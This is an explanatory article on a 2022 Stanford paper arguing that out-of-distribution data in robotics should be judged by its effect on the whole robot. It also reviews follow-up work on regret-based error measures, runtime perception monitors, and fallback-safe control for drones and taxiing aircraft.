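# "A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics" (Sinha et al., 2022)

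## What is the paper about, and what does it ask for?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs unlike the examples a machine-learning model was trained on. For a vision model trained on daytime photographs of streets, images taken at night are OOD, and the model's predictions may be wrong even though its confidence scores don't drop. Such errors make a photo-sorting program less accurate, but they can make a robot crash, because a robot acts on its predictions. Nobody can list in advance everything a robot will encounter on a street or in a home.

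*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha et al., 2022) argues that roboticists should judge unfamiliar data by its effect on a whole robot as it carries out a task, and it poses six research questions that follow from that position. Its authors are Rohan Sinha, Apoorva Sharma, Somrita Banerjee, Thomas Lew, Rachel Luo, Spencer Richards, Yixiao Sun, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone, all of Stanford University's Autonomous Systems Lab. They posted the paper in December 2022 on arXiv, a public repository that does not peer-review submissions, and revised it in 2023. NASA's University Leadership Initiative and KACST, a Saudi research agency, helped fund the work.

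Pavone directs the Stanford Autonomous Systems Laboratory. Sinha entered Stanford's doctoral programme only in summer 2022, according to Stanford University's *Rohan Sinha* page. The lab lists Sinha's field as trustworthy autonomy and out-of-distribution generalisation, Luo's as uncertainty in computer vision and robotics, and Banerjee's as space robotics. It also lists three coauthors as alumni, with Sharma now at NVIDIA Research, Schmerling at Waymo Research and Lew at the Toyota Research Institute.

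The paper is an agenda, made up of definitions, two imagined robots and the six questions. It contains no new algorithm or experiments, and Sinha and colleagues stress that it is not a comprehensive survey. Its value therefore depends on whether the questions were the right ones.

### Versions and publication

The lab's website also carries a manuscript of *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* laid out as a conference paper, with "Anonymous submission" in place of the authors' names. The argument, the two robots and the six questions are the same, mostly word for word, and the differences are small. In the arXiv text, for instance, Sinha and colleagues mention recent datasets built around tasks relevant to robotics, and they note that a small delivery drone may have a poor connection as well as little storage. In both texts, they complain that good results on the datasets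 researchers use to test OOD methods often leave it unclear how a robot will perform in use.

No peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared. The publication list *Rohan Sinha*, which runs to 2025, includes the paper only as a 2022 preprint. It gives both a preprint and a conference version for another of Sinha's 2022 papers, on detecting distribution shift online, so the missing entry is probably not an oversight. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) still cites the preprint. The words "Anonymous submission" mean only that the authors prepared the text for blind review, not that a venue accepted it.

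### Two imagined robots

Sinha and colleagues work through their questions using two near-future robots as examples, chosen because engineers would build them in opposite ways.

One example is a drone that delivers packages in a city. Its modular autonomy stack is a chain of separate programs that turns sensor readings into actions. A perception system estimates where the drone is and what surrounds it, a prediction module forecasts what other aircraft and people will do, a planner chooses a course, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. Several of these modules are learned models. The drone must avoid obstacles such as power lines, trees and other drones, and its designers can't anticipate all of them. It must also satisfy regulators who expect explainable decisions and a very low accident rate.

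The other robot is a mechanical arm that folds clothes, washes dishes and clears up rubbish in the home. These tasks vary too much for a hand-designed chain of modules, so a single neural network maps camera images and other observations directly to the arm's movements. Roboticists call such a mapping a policy. Engineers train this one in a laboratory or a simulator, on as wide a range of objects and tasks as they can arrange. Every real household still differs from the training conditions, if only because people own different pots and clothes.

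The difference in design affects what an engineer can check. In the drone, an engineer can inspect one module's output before the next module uses it, and can check the camera against a second sensor. The arm's policy isn't divided into modules, so it has to be checked from the outside, for example by comparing the grasp it proposes with one that an older, hand-written method would choose.

Both robots operate in a closed loop, which means their actions change what they sense next. An image classifier that mislabels one picture doesn't affect the next picture, but a drone that misjudges a gust drifts to a position where everything looks different, and which its training data may never have covered.

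### What makes data out-of-distribution?

Engineers tend to blame "OOD data" whenever a well-built model fails in use, but Sinha and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, presented at a machine-learning safety workshop the same year, Farquhar and Gal warned that this ambiguity may lead researchers to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when their result holds for one kind. Farquhar and Gal distinguish four kinds: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Sinha and colleagues instead separate two ways of looking at the problem, through distribution shift and through what they call functional uncertainty.

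Distribution shift is a property of populations of data. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer for it, such as the positions of any pedestrians. A joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of image and answer. Developers fit a model f to a finite set of pairs drawn independently from a training distribution, P_train, and the model later meets pairs from a test distribution, P_test. A shift has occurred when the two distributions differ. Since the joint distribution factors in two ways,

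p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y),

one factor can change while its partner stays fixed, and the common names for shifts follow from this.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, so the right answer for any given input stays the same. The paper's example is the drone's vision model, trained on daytime images and used at night. In a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not, as when a company takes its pedestrian detector to a country where more people walk but pedestrians look much the same. In a concept shift, the process that generates the data changes, so the relation between x and y no longer holds. The paper's example is a learned model of the drone's dynamics, which predicts how the aircraft will respond to a command. As the motors wear, the same command produces a different motion, and the predictions become dangerously inaccurate. Wear is gradual, but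 concepts can also change abruptly, for example when an important factor that the model never observed takes a new value.

The names matter because the remedies differ. Under a pure covariate shift, an engineer can estimate the model's average error in the new conditions from the old labelled data, by giving each training example the weight

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x).

Inputs that are twice as common in the new conditions as in training count double. This reweighting works because p(y | x) is the same in training and in the new conditions, so it cancels from the ratio of the joint distributions. If the drone's training set contains no night images, p_train(x) is zero where the new inputs lie, and reweighting daytime images gives no information about the dark. Under a concept shift, the training labels are wrong for the new conditions, so reweighting the inputs cannot repair the estimate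 even where the old and new inputs overlap.

Functional uncertainty is doubt about a particular trained model's prediction on a particular input. The engineer wants to map the model's domain of competence, the set of inputs on which its individual predictions can be trusted. An input can fall outside that domain even without a distribution shift. Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 shows a construction crane, both in training and in service. A training set of 10,000 independent frames has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no crane, but a fleet that processes a million frames will encounter about a hundred. The model may fail on cranes even though P_train and P_test are identical, because a finite sample represents rare inputs poorly or misses them. This doubt is usually called epistemic uncertainty. It comes from gaps in the makers' knowledge and in the model's data, and more data would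 reduce it.

Conversely, a shift may change features that the model does not use and leave its predictions as good as before. So the two views suit different decisions. A company deciding whether to open a service in another country needs the expected error over all flights there, which is defined over a distribution. A drone approaching an obstacle has to determine whether its model's prediction for the current image is reliable. Sinha and colleagues add that competence is meaningful only relative to a measure of performance, and that an engineer can choose a generic measure, such as the distance between predicted and true probabilities, or one that reflects how the prediction will be used. Their argument for judging the whole robot starts from that choice.

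### What machine learning offered in 2022

Machine-learning researchers already had four broad families of methods for handling OOD data. Domain generalisation means training a model, on data from P_train alone, to cope with an unknown P_test. This cannot work without some assumption about how far the two can differ. One line of work therefore optimises the worst case over a set of nearby distributions, though it is often unclear how large that set should be. Another tries to stop models from relying on accidental correlations. For example, a household robot may recognise a pan by the kitchen behind it and fail when the pan is on a sofa. In practice, larger models and more diverse data often helped most. Domain adaptation is easier because the developer also has some inputs from the new conditions, usually without labels, as when the drone company can make a few trial flights in a new country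 before it opens there. Anomaly detection does not change the model, but flags individual inputs that are far from the training data, as measured by a distance or a likelihood. The detector usually computes this on learned features, since raw images have too many dimensions. The fourth family estimates how confident to be in a model's output. Calibration adjusts the model's confidence to match its actual error rate, and conformal inference produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, but both tend to become less accurate under the shifts for which a robot needs them. Neural classifiers in particular often assign high confidence to wrong answers on OOD inputs.

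Later work has sharpened some of these doubts. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the popular detectors that rely on the features or confidence of an ordinary classifier. They argue that a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs has no reason to recognise that a picture shows neither, and that there is no simple fix. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) defines the generalisation problem for robots more broadly than in terms of images and labels, and also counts differences in task, dynamics, reward and observation history as shifts. A new object may seem closely related to familiar ones but call for a different action. The paper leaves open whether more diverse data would be enough for such cases, or whether models need to reason explicitly about objects, tasks and physical contact.

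### Three timescales, six questions

Sinha and colleagues sort the problems that these methods leave to roboticists by how long they take to unfold.

The shortest timescale is the single decision. Sinha et al. argue that safety is almost impossible to prove without restrictive assumptions, because engineers cannot identify everything in the world that affects a learned component. They therefore emphasise runtime monitors, programs that watch the robot in operation and raise an alarm when something is about to go wrong. After an alarm, the drone must still act because it is in mid-air, and the safer behaviour it switches to, called a fallback, may bring its own hazards. For example, an emergency landing with limited sensing could end on a busy road.

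An episode is one continuous run of a task, such as a delivery flight. Standard theory assumes that test inputs are independent. Developers shuffle images from many trips and many kinds of weather when they train a model, but a vehicle will probably see only one kind of weather on any one trip, so its errors cluster together. A single missed detection may be harmless, and Sinha et al. ask how many in a row it takes to cause a failure. The robot also has some control over how far its inputs differ from the training data. For example, if engineers gathered data with a slow, cautious drone, its models of other aircraft will cover the situations it meets when flying gently but not those it meets when flying aggressively.

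The longest timescale is the data lifecycle, in which a company repeatedly deploys robots, collects data and retrains the models. Adding all the new data to the old won't necessarily fix the problem. Suppose engineers train an arm on ten household tasks for the best average score. The arm may get better at loading the dishwasher but worse at sweeping, so a customer who mostly wants the floor swept gets a robot that sweeps poorly, even though its average score in the lab was good. A small drone also can't store everything it records, and keeping only the moments before an accident would discard most of the useful data, because component errors in a reliable system are common but almost never lead to accidents.

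Each timescale yields two questions:

| Timescale | Question |
|---|---|
| Single decision | 1. Can a robot use information from its whole autonomy stack to detect that a system relying on a learned model will perform poorly, before a failure occurs? |
| Single decision | 2. Can engineers design decision-making that works together with such a monitor and stays safe when the learned model is unreliable? |
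| Episode | 3. Can methods take account of the fact that inputs within one episode resemble one another, so that errors persist? |
| Episode | 4. Can a robot choose its actions so as to reduce the difference between its present conditions and its training data? |
| Data lifecycle | 5. How can engineers use data from varied operations to make learned models more robust? |
| Data lifecycle | 6. Which operational data should engineers collect, store and label to improve the models efficiently? |

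## Why judge unfamiliar data by its effect on the whole robot, and who has adopted this view?

All six questions rest on the premise that engineers should measure how unfamiliar data affects a robot's behaviour. A component-level measurement evaluates one learned model in isolation, while a system-level measurement evaluates the behaviour of the whole robot. Most machine-learning benchmarks are component-level because they measure how far a model's accuracy falls on independently drawn out-of-distribution examples.

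Sinha and colleagues argue that such a figure can't show whether a robot is safe. The model is one part of a feedback loop, so its output affects the robot only through the actions that the planner and controllers base on it. The harm an error does also depends on the robot's state and task. In the paper's example, a drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away is less likely to crash than one that fails to detect a nearby tree. At high speed, one missed detection can make an obstacle impossible to avoid. Other parts of the stack affect the outcome too. A range sensor may detect a tree that the camera model missed, or a planner may make the error worse by accelerating into what looks like empty air.

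An invented example shows how far the two kinds of measurement can diverge. Suppose a company tests two obstacle detectors on the same 1,000 frames, each containing one obstacle. Detector A misses 20 distant birds and detector B misses 5 nearby trees, so A has an error rate of 2 per cent and B of 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that a missed distant bird leads to a collision once in 1,000 times and a missed nearby tree once in five. The expected numbers of collisions are

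A: 20 × 0.001 = 0.02

B: 5 × 0.2 = 1.0

B is four times as accurate but causes 50 times as many collisions. Which detector is safer also depends on the rest of the drone. If a laser sensor detects 99 of every 100 trees that the camera model misses, B's collision figure falls to 0.01 and B becomes the safer choice.

Sinha and colleagues still consider component-level measures useful. They call estimating a model's functional uncertainty an important first step, but want engineers to work out how that uncertainty propagates through later decisions.

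### Earlier versions of the argument

Parts of this argument were published before December 2022. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe. Their method uses a generative model, which learns what training images look like, to map an unfamiliar image to training images it might correspond to. If the unfamiliar part of the image doesn't affect the task, these candidates lead to similar predictions and the robot can carry on, but if it does, the predictions differ and the robot's uncertainty rises. On a collision-prediction task with simulated and real data, the method improved four standard neural-network approaches, allowing a better balance between driving autonomously for longer and avoiding crashes.

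Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made a related case a month before Sinha and colleagues posted their paper. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer, and argue that a runtime monitor should reject whatever lies outside this set. They call the task out-of-model-scope detection. It avoids the problem of defining OOD data, since an engineer with labelled examples can simply check whether the model was right.

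Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection substitutes for error detection by simulating a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD image and accepts every familiar one. They tried it with two image-classification networks on 27 OOD datasets. Even when the OOD images showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors in at least half the tests, because models also make mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the images had altered lighting or blur, or had been deliberately attacked. It also rejected many correct answers. One network classified 94 per cent of the original test images correctly and 80 per cent after a moderate increase in brightness, so a detector that rejects all the brightened images discards mostly correct predictions.

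These were small benchmark images, not robot data, and the scheme counts every error the same, whether or not it matters. So Guérin and colleagues establish only that unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions are different things, though they mention a companion paper of theirs that evaluates monitors within the entire system. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, adopts their distinction outright, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based landing, calls it an important refinement.

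A wrong prediction can also be harmless. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a self-driving car that expects a neighbouring car to stay in its lane. The error is dangerous if the neighbour turns into the self-driving car's path, but harmless if it turns the other way, even though the prediction is just as wrong. This paper predates Sinha et al. (2022) and shares a coauthor with it, Pavone.

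Farid and colleagues separate the two cases using the planner's cost, a number that rises when, for example, another vehicle comes too close. The prediction model generates M possible futures, and the planner computes the cost of each. The detector compares the actual cost with these M predicted costs and raises an alarm if no more than n of them are higher. Suppose M is 60, n is zero, and an anomaly means a cost in the top 5 per cent of what the model expected. A false alarm is possible only if all 60 samples fall outside that top 5 per cent, which has a probability of 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. However, the proven limits on false alarms and on missed anomalies add up to 1, so a strong guarantee against one means almost no guarantee against the other.

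In tests the detector kept both rates fairly low. Farid and colleagues labelled harmful mispredictions by hand in 260 driving scenarios and scored each detector by the area under its ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Theirs scored 0.946, against 0.693 for a likelihood detector, which flagged any movement with a low predicted probability. Two existing cost-based detectors scored 0.91 and 0.93, so most of the gain seems to come from using cost at all. The labels favoured detectors designed to find harm, but there was also a second test, on recordings of human driving without collisions. There the likelihood detector flagged 58.5 per cent of cases, far too many for a car to brake at each one, and the new detector flagged about 6 per cent.

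### Regret as a test of the argument

The main early test by researchers who cite the paper came from outside Stanford. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, cite Sinha and colleagues for the claim that errors in one component don't always lead to bad decisions by the robot. They measure the effect of a misprediction by regret, the difference between the best the robot could have done in hindsight and what it did:

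regret = max_a R(a) − R(â).

Here R(a) is the reward for action a, given how the people nearby actually behaved, and â is the action the robot took. A large regret means better predictions could have led to a better choice.

Rewards are hard to compare between situations. In one simulated scene, a car wrongly expected a stopped truck to move, changed lane and hit it. In another, the car swerved aggressively at an intersection to avoid traffic. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, which makes the swerve look slightly worse than the crash. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities,

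P(a) = exp R(a) / Σ exp R(a′),

with the sum running over all the actions the car could have taken, and define generalised regret as max P(a) − P(â). This lies between 0 and 1. The crash now scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

The new scores agree with intuition, but perhaps not for the reason intended. If the best action's reward exceeds the chosen action's by 11.4, the formula makes the best action about 90,000 times as probable. The chosen action's probability is then practically zero, so the score is almost exactly the best action's probability. The truck scene scores higher because its best option stood out more clearly, while at the intersection the other options shared 66 per cent of the probability. The score therefore measures how clearly the robot missed its best option, which is related to, but different from, the damage done.

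The probabilistic form also works for planners without a reward function. Some neural planners learn which movements are likely and never compute a reward, and their own probabilities can take the place of P. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal near a pedestrian. Regret was 0.31 when a misprediction brought the robot and the pedestrian unexpectedly close, but only 0.05 when a misprediction did not affect the robot's path.

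In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues ran a planner with a prediction model trained on recordings of real traffic in 96 simulated driving scenes. The simulated drivers behaved differently from the real ones, and the model's average error rose by about two-thirds. The researchers then selected the 20 worst scenes by prediction error and the 20 worst by regret. The two sets overlapped by only 35 per cent. In one scene that ranked among the worst only by prediction error, most of the error came from a distant vehicle that the model repeatedly predicted would change lanes. The two versions of regret matched on 95 per cent of scenes, so converting to probabilities made very little difference in this experiment.

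They also tested whether high-regret scenes are more useful for retraining. They set aside 20 of the 96 scenes, three of them high-regret, and fine-tuned the prediction model on different selections from the other 76. The results on the three high-regret test scenes, averaged over three training runs for each fine-tuned model, were:

| Scenes used for fine-tuning | Collision cost | Generalised regret |
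|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Choosing scenes by regret reduced collision cost by 65 per cent, about twice the reduction from random scenes. Training on all the data worked better still, so the reason to select scenes is to save training, which matters more as a fleet's recordings accumulate. These results come from only three test scenes, and the high-regret data had no advantage over random data in reducing regret, even though it was chosen by regret. This may be because the regret score barely changes once the chosen action is much worse than the best one, so a mild collision and a severe one can receive nearly the same score. On the 17 low-regret test scenes, the choice of training data made little clear difference to collision cost.

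### Failures of robot arms

The evidence so far comes mostly from driving, where a separate planner makes costs easy to compute. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view about robot arms without citing Sinha and colleagues. They note that many OOD inputs cause no failure and that policies also fail on familiar inputs. Their system, RoboMD, uses reinforcement learning to search for changes in the surroundings, such as a red table or dimmer light, that make an arm's policy fail.

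In an appendix, Sagar and colleagues report how well two small image networks, which they describe as OOD detectors, recognised failures in three simulated tasks:

| Task | First network: failures caught / false alarms | Second network: failures caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 39% / 26% | 60% / 66% |
| Can | 7% / 8% | 10% / 16% |
| Lift | 8% / 13% | 47% / 49% |

In five of the six cases, the network flagged successes more often than failures, which is worse than guessing. This is weak evidence against OOD detection because both networks end in a layer that sorts images into two classes, as an ordinary classifier does. The results may show only that small classifiers are bad at recognising failures.

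RoboMD's retraining result is more informative. The current version of the paper reports that fine-tuning an arm's policy on the failures RoboMD ranked highest raised its accuracy from 68 to 93 per cent. Fine-tuning on all known failures reached 85 per cent and used 9.0 gigabytes of data instead of 1.3. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, using the full dataset worked better than using the selected data. Both studies suggest that observed failures are a good guide to which data to use, but their results differ on whether adding the rest of the data helps.

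### Objections

A system-level measure requires somebody to decide what counts as a bad outcome. Farid and colleagues' recordings didn't include the human drivers' goals, so they calculated cost from distance and time to collision instead. They also had to decide how unusual a cost must be to count as an anomaly. When they used the conventional top 5 per cent, a detector calibrated to miss at most 5 per cent of anomalies missed 14 per cent of the errors that human labellers considered harmful. A threshold near the top 35 per cent matched the labels better. Probabilistic regret removes the need for an explicit reward, but it still depends on the planner to evaluate actions well, so it won't reflect a hazard that the planner doesn't account for.

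System-level results also apply only to the robot tested. A company that sells an obstacle detector to ten drone makers can publish one accuracy figure, but it would need ten sets of collision figures, and a new set whenever a customer changed its planner. That expense doesn't justify preferring the single figure, because the same detector can be the safer choice on one drone and the more dangerous one on another, as in the invented example of the laser sensor.

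A more serious difficulty is that a system-level measure may depend on a model that fails on unfamiliar data. When Nakamura and colleagues applied Farid and colleagues' detector to their simulated traffic, it flagged every scene. They suspect that the prediction model, which was trained on real traffic, predicted the wrong costs in every scene, so the actual costs always looked abnormal. Regret avoids this problem because it uses what the other drivers did instead of the model's predictions. But their actions are known only afterwards, so regret in this form can sort recordings but can't warn a robot before a crash. Very unfamiliar data can also make the regret estimate unreliable when a neural planner supplies the probabilities. Nakamura and colleagues suggest adding an anomaly detector to catch such cases, which would mean supporting the system-level measure with a component-level one.

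Component tests are also easier to run, and they show an engineer what to repair, whereas a crash could be caused by the camera model, the predictor or the planner. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whole-robot experiments are hard to arrange, because common simulators are inflexible and a robot must first work reliably in ordinary conditions. Researchers often settle for simple changes, such as replacing cups with bowls or sending a motorway planner to a roundabout. Nakamura and colleagues found that models with lower prediction error also drove better in high-regret scenes, but that prediction error did not track driving performance in low-regret scenes. Their results suggest that an engineer could use a system-level measure to find the scenes where prediction errors affect driving, then run component tests on those.

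### Who has taken up the view?

Bajcsy teaches the paper's distinction in *System-Level Anomalies*, a lecture for Carnegie Mellon University's course on embodied AI safety. The slides include a credit to Sinha and colleagues for the idea of system-level errors, which Bajcsy draws as a subset of prediction errors. In one exercise, students look for failures in a delivery drone that now uses a large language model as its task planner. Bajcsy also coauthored the regret study, so the lecture and the study are evidence of interest from only one research group.

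The paper's influence is clearest in two workshops, though neither was independent of it. The first took place at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning in Atlanta. Its themes included the paper's three timescales, and its description, probably written by people close to the paper, repeats parts of the paper nearly word for word. The speakers in the final program were less closely connected to the paper and included Drago Anguelov of the self-driving company Waymo, but several of the talks were about making models generalise better, which doesn't require a system-level view.

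The Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Los Angeles (RSS, 2025) hosted the second workshop, whose website has a Stanford address. The organisers kept the data lifecycle as a theme and added the re-certification of robots after retraining, but no longer gave the episode its own heading. Their *call for papers* (2025) invited work on individual components as well as on full systems and fleets. The talks in the 2025 *final program* show that the field remained unsettled. Ludwig Schmidt argued that the unusual robustness of CLIP, a model that links images and text, comes from its training data, which is a component-level explanation. Huazhe Xu's talk was titled "Robot OOD Generalization Does Not Exist". Bajcsy argued that a robot must be able to respond to OOD conditions as well as detect them.

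## Can a robot notice that it is about to fail and fall back safely?

An alarm helps only if the robot can then do something safe. Sinha and colleagues therefore wanted engineers to design the monitor, planner and fallback together. In 2022, they considered this joint design problem largely unstudied for systems as complex as the delivery drone.

Some robots have an easy fallback. The household arm, for example, can leave an unrecognised object alone. But if the drone's obstacle detector fails above a busy road, it is too late to find a safe response. The drone should start crossing only after checking that it can reach one side of the road without its camera.

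### Keeping an escape route open

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) turned this idea into an algorithm. Model predictive control (MPC) is a standard way of steering machines. At each time step, the controller uses a model of the robot's motion to predict where different sequences of commands would lead over the next few seconds. Among the sequences that keep the robot within its safety limits, it picks the one that best meets its objective. It carries out only the first command, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Fallback-Safe MPC uses a robust version, in which the limits must hold for every disturbance and measurement error within stated ranges.

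The method rests on three definitions. Let x be the robot's true state, such as its position, tilt and velocity, and let x̂ be the estimate that the learned perception system produces. The perception error bound is a set E of errors that the controller can tolerate. Perception is reliable as long as

x − x̂ ∈ E,

and any larger error is a perception fault. Engineers choose E. A large set makes the robot more cautious in normal operation, and a small one makes it abandon its task more often.

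The fallback measurement, y = g(x), is the information that stays accurate when perception fails, such as the tilt and velocity a drone gets from its internal sensors. It is not enough to reconstruct the full state.

A recovery set, X_R, is a set of safe states in which the robot can remain using y alone. Formally, there must be a recovery policy π_R such that

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every w in W,

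where f gives the robot's next state and W contains all the disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that the engineers allow for. A drone that has landed in a field with its motors off satisfies this condition, because it no longer needs to see obstacles.

At every step the planner computes two plans that begin with the same command. The nominal plan pursues the task. The fallback plan relies only on y and must bring the robot into the recovery set X_R within T + 1 steps, where T is the planning horizon, without breaking a safety limit. After the robot carries out the shared command, the rest of the fallback plan still leads to X_R, so the robot can follow it if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step. If there is no alarm, the robot could extend the old fallback plan by one step of the recovery policy, so at least one valid fallback plan still exists. By induction, the robot always has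 a valid fallback plan, provided that it had one at the start and that the monitor catches the first fault.

Two simulations of a simplified quadrotor show the effect. In one, the drone's vision fails while it is landing by camera. An ordinary robust controller, which assumes that perception always works, crashes the drone, while Fallback-Safe MPC aborts the landing and climbs away. In the other, the drone has to cross a strip of unsafe ground, such as a road, with a recovery set on each side. Fallback-Safe MPC keeps a route open to the near side, slows down, and switches to the far side once it finds a feasible route there. With a controller that looks for a fallback only after the fault, the drone comes down in the unsafe strip. The simulations are illustrations and don't measure success rates, and they test only the planner because the drone had a perfect monitor.

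### Setting the alarm threshold

A real robot can't check whether x − x̂ lies in E, because it doesn't know x. It has only an anomaly score, such as a number that rises when the camera image looks unlike the training images. Engineers must decide how high a score should trigger the alarm. Fallback-Safe MPC sets this threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among scores from past examples. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution or how good the score is.

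Engineers first record runs in which they know the robot's true state. For each run with a perception fault, they note the anomaly score at the first fault, and these scores form the set A. Using one score per run keeps the scores independent, which scores from successive frames would not be. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm unless the current score is lower than nearly all the scores in A. The resulting guarantee is

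P(safe for the whole episode) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV.

"Safe" means the robot's state and commands stay within their limits. The risk tolerance δ is the miss rate the engineers set in the monitor. |A| is the number of recorded faults, and the term 1/(|A| + 1) appears because that number is finite. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of first faults in the recorded runs and in deployment, where each fault is described by the true state, the estimate and the anomaly score. It is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It is zero if the engineers record their runs in the same mix of conditions and with the same controller as in deployment, using the known true state to trigger the fallback.

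Suppose a company wants a total risk of at most 0.05 and TV is zero. The monitor can then use a working tolerance of

δ = 0.05 − 1/(|A| + 1).

With 19 recorded faults the working tolerance is zero, and the monitor can meet the target only by sounding the alarm constantly. The company therefore needs at least 20 faults. With 99 faults the working tolerance is 0.04, and the alarm sounds whenever the score exceeds the fourth-lowest score in A. A new fault is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it ranks among the lowest four and goes unnoticed is 4 per cent. An uninformative anomaly score doesn't break this guarantee, but it causes more false alarms.

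The 5 per cent risk in the proof pessimistically assumes that every episode contains a fault, so the risk to an aircraft is much lower when faults are rare. If one flight in 1,000 has a perception fault and the monitor misses 5 per cent of them, an undetected fault occurs in one flight in 20,000. But the company would also need about 20,000 flights to record 20 faults for calibration, unless it can provoke them in trials or simulation.

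### The taxiing aircraft

The researchers tested the complete system in a photorealistic flight simulator, where an aircraft taxied along a runway at about 5 metres per second. A neural network estimated its heading and its distance from the centre line. They trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, then exposed it to night, rain, snow, motion blur and image noise. In 20 demonstration runs, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway every time.

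The safety limit was 6 metres from the centre line. A perception fault was an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. Only about a third of the runs included bad conditions, so the calibration runs probably contained no more than a few dozen faults, compared with the 40,000 images needed to train the network.

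The monitor missed a smaller share of faults than the proven bound at every setting, and it raised almost no false alarms for total risks as low as 5 per cent. With the risk set at 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80 per cent of the runs in which it braked, it would otherwise have failed.

The remaining stops, up to a fifth, were unnecessary for the robot as a whole, because the monitor checks for perception errors above a fixed size and some of those errors would have been harmless. Fallback-Safe MPC therefore answers the second research question better than the first. It makes the response safe, but its alarm still depends on the accuracy of one component. The robot also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, even if the rain stops.

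The method's main limit is that calibration needs examples of the failures. It suits a company that expects different conditions, such as European runways instead of American ones, and can run trials there first. An unanticipated shift makes TV larger. If TV were 0.3, the guarantee in the example above would fall from 95 to 65 per cent. Engineers can't calculate TV without data from the new conditions.

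### Hazards that depend on context

Some dangers involve no perception error in this sense. A drone may correctly locate a landing pad on a building that is on fire. A car's vision system may correctly recognise the shape of a stop sign that is only a picture on a billboard. In these cases, called semantic anomalies, the objects are ordinary but the context makes the usual response wrong. Elhafsi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a large language model could recognise semantic anomalies from a text description of the scene. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues wrote in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) that the earlier work didn't offer a practical way to connect the model to a moving robot's controls, and they built a two-stage system called AESOP to do so.

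AESOP's fast stage uses a language model to turn a description of what the robot sees into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It compares the current embedding e with the embeddings e_i of earlier, uneventful observations. The simplest anomaly score is

s = −max_i (e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖),

which is high when nothing in the robot's experience resembles the present scene. The alarm threshold is typically the 95th percentile of the scores of normal observations. Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, this stage needs no recorded failures, but it also has no proven limit on how many anomalies it misses.

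An alarm starts the slow stage, in which a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, selects one of several recovery sets that engineers have prepared. This takes time, and a drone in flight may become unable to reach some of these sets while it waits. AESOP's planner therefore assumes that the answer will arrive within K time steps and computes a route to each available recovery set, with the same commands on every route for the first K steps. After an alarm, the drone follows these shared commands, usually slowing down, and can still reach each of those sets when the answer arrives.

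The researchers proved that the robot then reaches the selected recovery set within T + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the language model answers on time, that the robot's estimate of its physical state is exact and that its model of its own motion is correct, so it leaves out the errors and disturbances that Fallback-Safe MPC was designed to handle. The proof also doesn't cover whether the fast stage detects the hazard or the language model makes the right choice.

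In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, AESOP always reached the recovery set that the language model had selected. A planner that prepared no fallback did so in 15 per cent of flights, and a version of the older Fallback-Safe MPC in 23 per cent. The test put Fallback-Safe MPC at a disadvantage. It was designed to act at the moment of the alarm, but here it continued its task until the language model answered, by which time the selected site was often out of reach. AESOP's perfect result follows from the design, since the simulation guaranteed an answer within 1.5 seconds.

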